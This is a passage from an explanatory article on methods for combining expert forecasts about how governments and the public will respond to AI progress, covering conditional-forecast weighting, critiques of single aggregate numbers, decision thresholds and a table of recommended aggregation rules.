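The method also becomes impractical when there are many possible answers. If a panel ranks six policies by how soon the US will adopt them, there are 720 possible rankings, and the original method needs a prediction for each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) develops a version that works with partial votes and predictions.

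### Averaging conditional forecasts

The earlier forecasters A and B both gave a licensing law a 15% chance overall, A with a 10% chance of rapid AI progress and B with 50%. If we average their answers separately, we get a 30% chance of rapid progress, a 42.5% chance of the law if progress is rapid and a 7.5% chance if it isn't. The overall chance is then:

0.3 × 42.5% + 0.7 × 7.5% = 18%

The combined forecast is higher than either forecaster's own because A's high conditional forecast of 60% is for a scenario that A considers unlikely, and averaging in B's forecast makes that scenario three times as likely.

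To avoid this, we can weight each conditional forecast by the probability its author gave to the condition:

- If progress is rapid: (0.1 × 60% + 0.5 × 25%) / (0.1 + 0.5) = 30.8%
- If it isn't: (0.9 × 10% + 0.5 × 5%) / (0.9 + 0.5) = 8.2%

The overall chance is now 0.3 × 30.8% + 0.7 × 8.2% = 15%. Karger and colleagues used the same kind of weighting when they split the variation in economists' forecasts.

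The weighted version is consistent but not always the most useful. It gives B five times as much influence as A on the forecast of what happens if progress is rapid, only because B thinks rapid progress is more likely. If rapid progress arrives, B will have been right about the technology, but that wouldn't show that B understands legislatures.

If A is a political scientist and B is an AI researcher, a planner might take the probability of rapid progress from B and the probabilities of the law passing with and without it from A. The resulting forecast is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%, more than twice either expert's own forecast. It may well be the best of the three, but the planner should present it as a new forecast with its own assumptions, not as the panel's opinion. Taking the median of each part can cause the same inconsistency as averaging the parts separately.

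### The case against a single number

Some researchers think organizers usually shouldn't combine forecasts at all. In a 1996 essay on climate experts, David Keith argued that the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is correct. If two more experts who say 5% joined the panel of five, the mean would fall from 39% to 29%, even though the newcomers might just be colleagues of the panelist who already said 5%. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* points out that organizers usually choose experts to cover the main schools of thought, not in proportion to how many people belong to each, so the number of panelists who hold a view means little.

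Morgan generally prefers to show the range of answers. He argues that a combined forecast may not represent anyone's view if the experts have very different models of how the world works. The expert at 5% may think that governments only regulate how people use AI, while the expert at 90% may think that governments treat powerful AI as a weapon. Neither theory leads to the combined forecast of 39%.

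Suppose one expert is 90% sure that the first restriction will come between 2027 and 2029, and another is 90% sure that it will come between 2045 and 2049. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2036 to 2039, a period that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the full distributions keeps both peaks, but a reader who sees only the median of the result won't know about them. LEAP's median forecasts of 2028, 2030 and 2034 combine the experts' answers separately at each percentage level, so they show how unsure a typical expert is but leave out much of the disagreement between experts.

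Combining forecasts can also hide outcomes that are unlikely but very harmful. If four experts give mass unrest over AI a 0.1% chance and a fifth gives it 20%, the median is 0.1%, the logarithmic pool is 0.3% and the mean is 4.1%. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing unrest would calculate an expected loss about 40 times as high using the mean as using the median. It would do better to find out why the fifth expert's estimate is so high than to rely on any of these figures.

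Morgan warns most firmly against putting a combined forecast into a nonlinear model, where doubling an input doesn't double the output. For example, a company might want to know its chance of getting through ten years without a ban. If two experts put the yearly risk at 2% and 30%, their answers imply chances of 82% and 3%, which average 42%. If the company averages the yearly risks first and uses 16%, it gets only 17%.

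Morgan doubts that anyone has predictive expertise on outcomes that depend mainly on individual and social behavior. The response to superintelligence is such an outcome, and no rule for combining forecasts can correct for a lack of expertise. His paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) recommends asking experts for such judgments only when the best available research isn't enough to support a timely decision.

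### Why a decision still needs some weighting

People who refuse to combine forecasts still have to act. Suppose a company can spend $30 million now to avoid a $100 million loss if a government restricts its next release. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a restriction is above 30%. The mean, trimmed mean and logarithmic pool are all above 30%, the extremized pool is below it, and the median is exactly 30%. If the company looks at the five separate forecasts and decides to prepare, it has given the experts at 60% and 90% enough weight to justify the spending. A formula at least makes the weights visible, so that others can challenge them.

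Keeping every expert's forecast separate can also be impractical. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, which is about medical decisions, accepts that this is sometimes reasonable but notes that a larger model often needs a single distribution for each input. If five experts disagree about each of five inputs, there are 3,125 combinations to run.

But the choice of rule often doesn't matter. If preparing cost $10 million, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 10%, and all five rules would lead to the same decision. A planner can check in minutes whether the choice matters before spending time on it.

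### Reporting the whole distribution

Organizers can publish a combined number and also show the disagreement behind it. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests that when experts disagree because they belong to different schools of thought, analysts should test how each view affects the decision. For the release question, a report might explain that two experts gave 10% or less because they expect governments to regulate only the use of AI, two gave 60% or more because they expect a security agency to step in, and one gave 30%.

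Karger and colleagues reported their five groups separately, which lets readers see whether AI company employees and economists expect different things. But people within each group disagreed more than the groups disagreed with each other, so group medians alone would have hidden most of the disagreement. A report also needs to show the spread within each group for each scenario, since the economists' forecasts were fairly close together overall but covered a much wider range of outcomes under rapid AI progress.

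### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on what the number is for. McAndrew and colleagues, in a review of ways to combine expert forecasts, distinguish methods that aim for accuracy from methods that aim to represent a group's shared uncertainty. The evidence for particular choices is often thin. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical support for recommendations on almost every part of the process. With that caution, these are reasonable defaults for forecasts of how people and governments will respond to AI:

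| Purpose | Rule |
|---|---|
| Describe what experts think | Show every answer by group, with the median and interquartile range |
| Get one probability for a decision | Use the logarithmic pool without extremizing, after dealing with zeros |
| Prepare for an unlikely disaster | Use the mean, and investigate the highest answers |
| Forecast a date or an amount | Average the full distributions, and show any separate peaks |
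| Supply a larger model | Run the model once per expert, then combine the results |
| Combine conditional forecasts | Weight each by the probability its author gave the condition, or take each part from the relevant specialists and say so |
| Forecast many similar questions that will resolve soon | Estimate extremizing and performance weights from past results |

An organizer could apply the table in four steps:

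1. Write down the purpose and the rule before anyone answers. Otherwise someone who wants a law can choose the mean of 39%, and someone who opposes it can choose the extremized 27%.
2. Collect the answers privately, with reasons and ranges, and keep the first-round answers even if the panel later discusses them.
3. Calculate the result with the chosen rule and with at least two others. If they all lead to the same decision, the choice of rule can be left there.
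4. If they lead to different decisions, find out which experts cause the difference and what they believe. In the five-expert panel, the planner would ask the experts at 60% and 90% which agency they expect to act and under what law, then ask the other three whether that agency has the power to do it.
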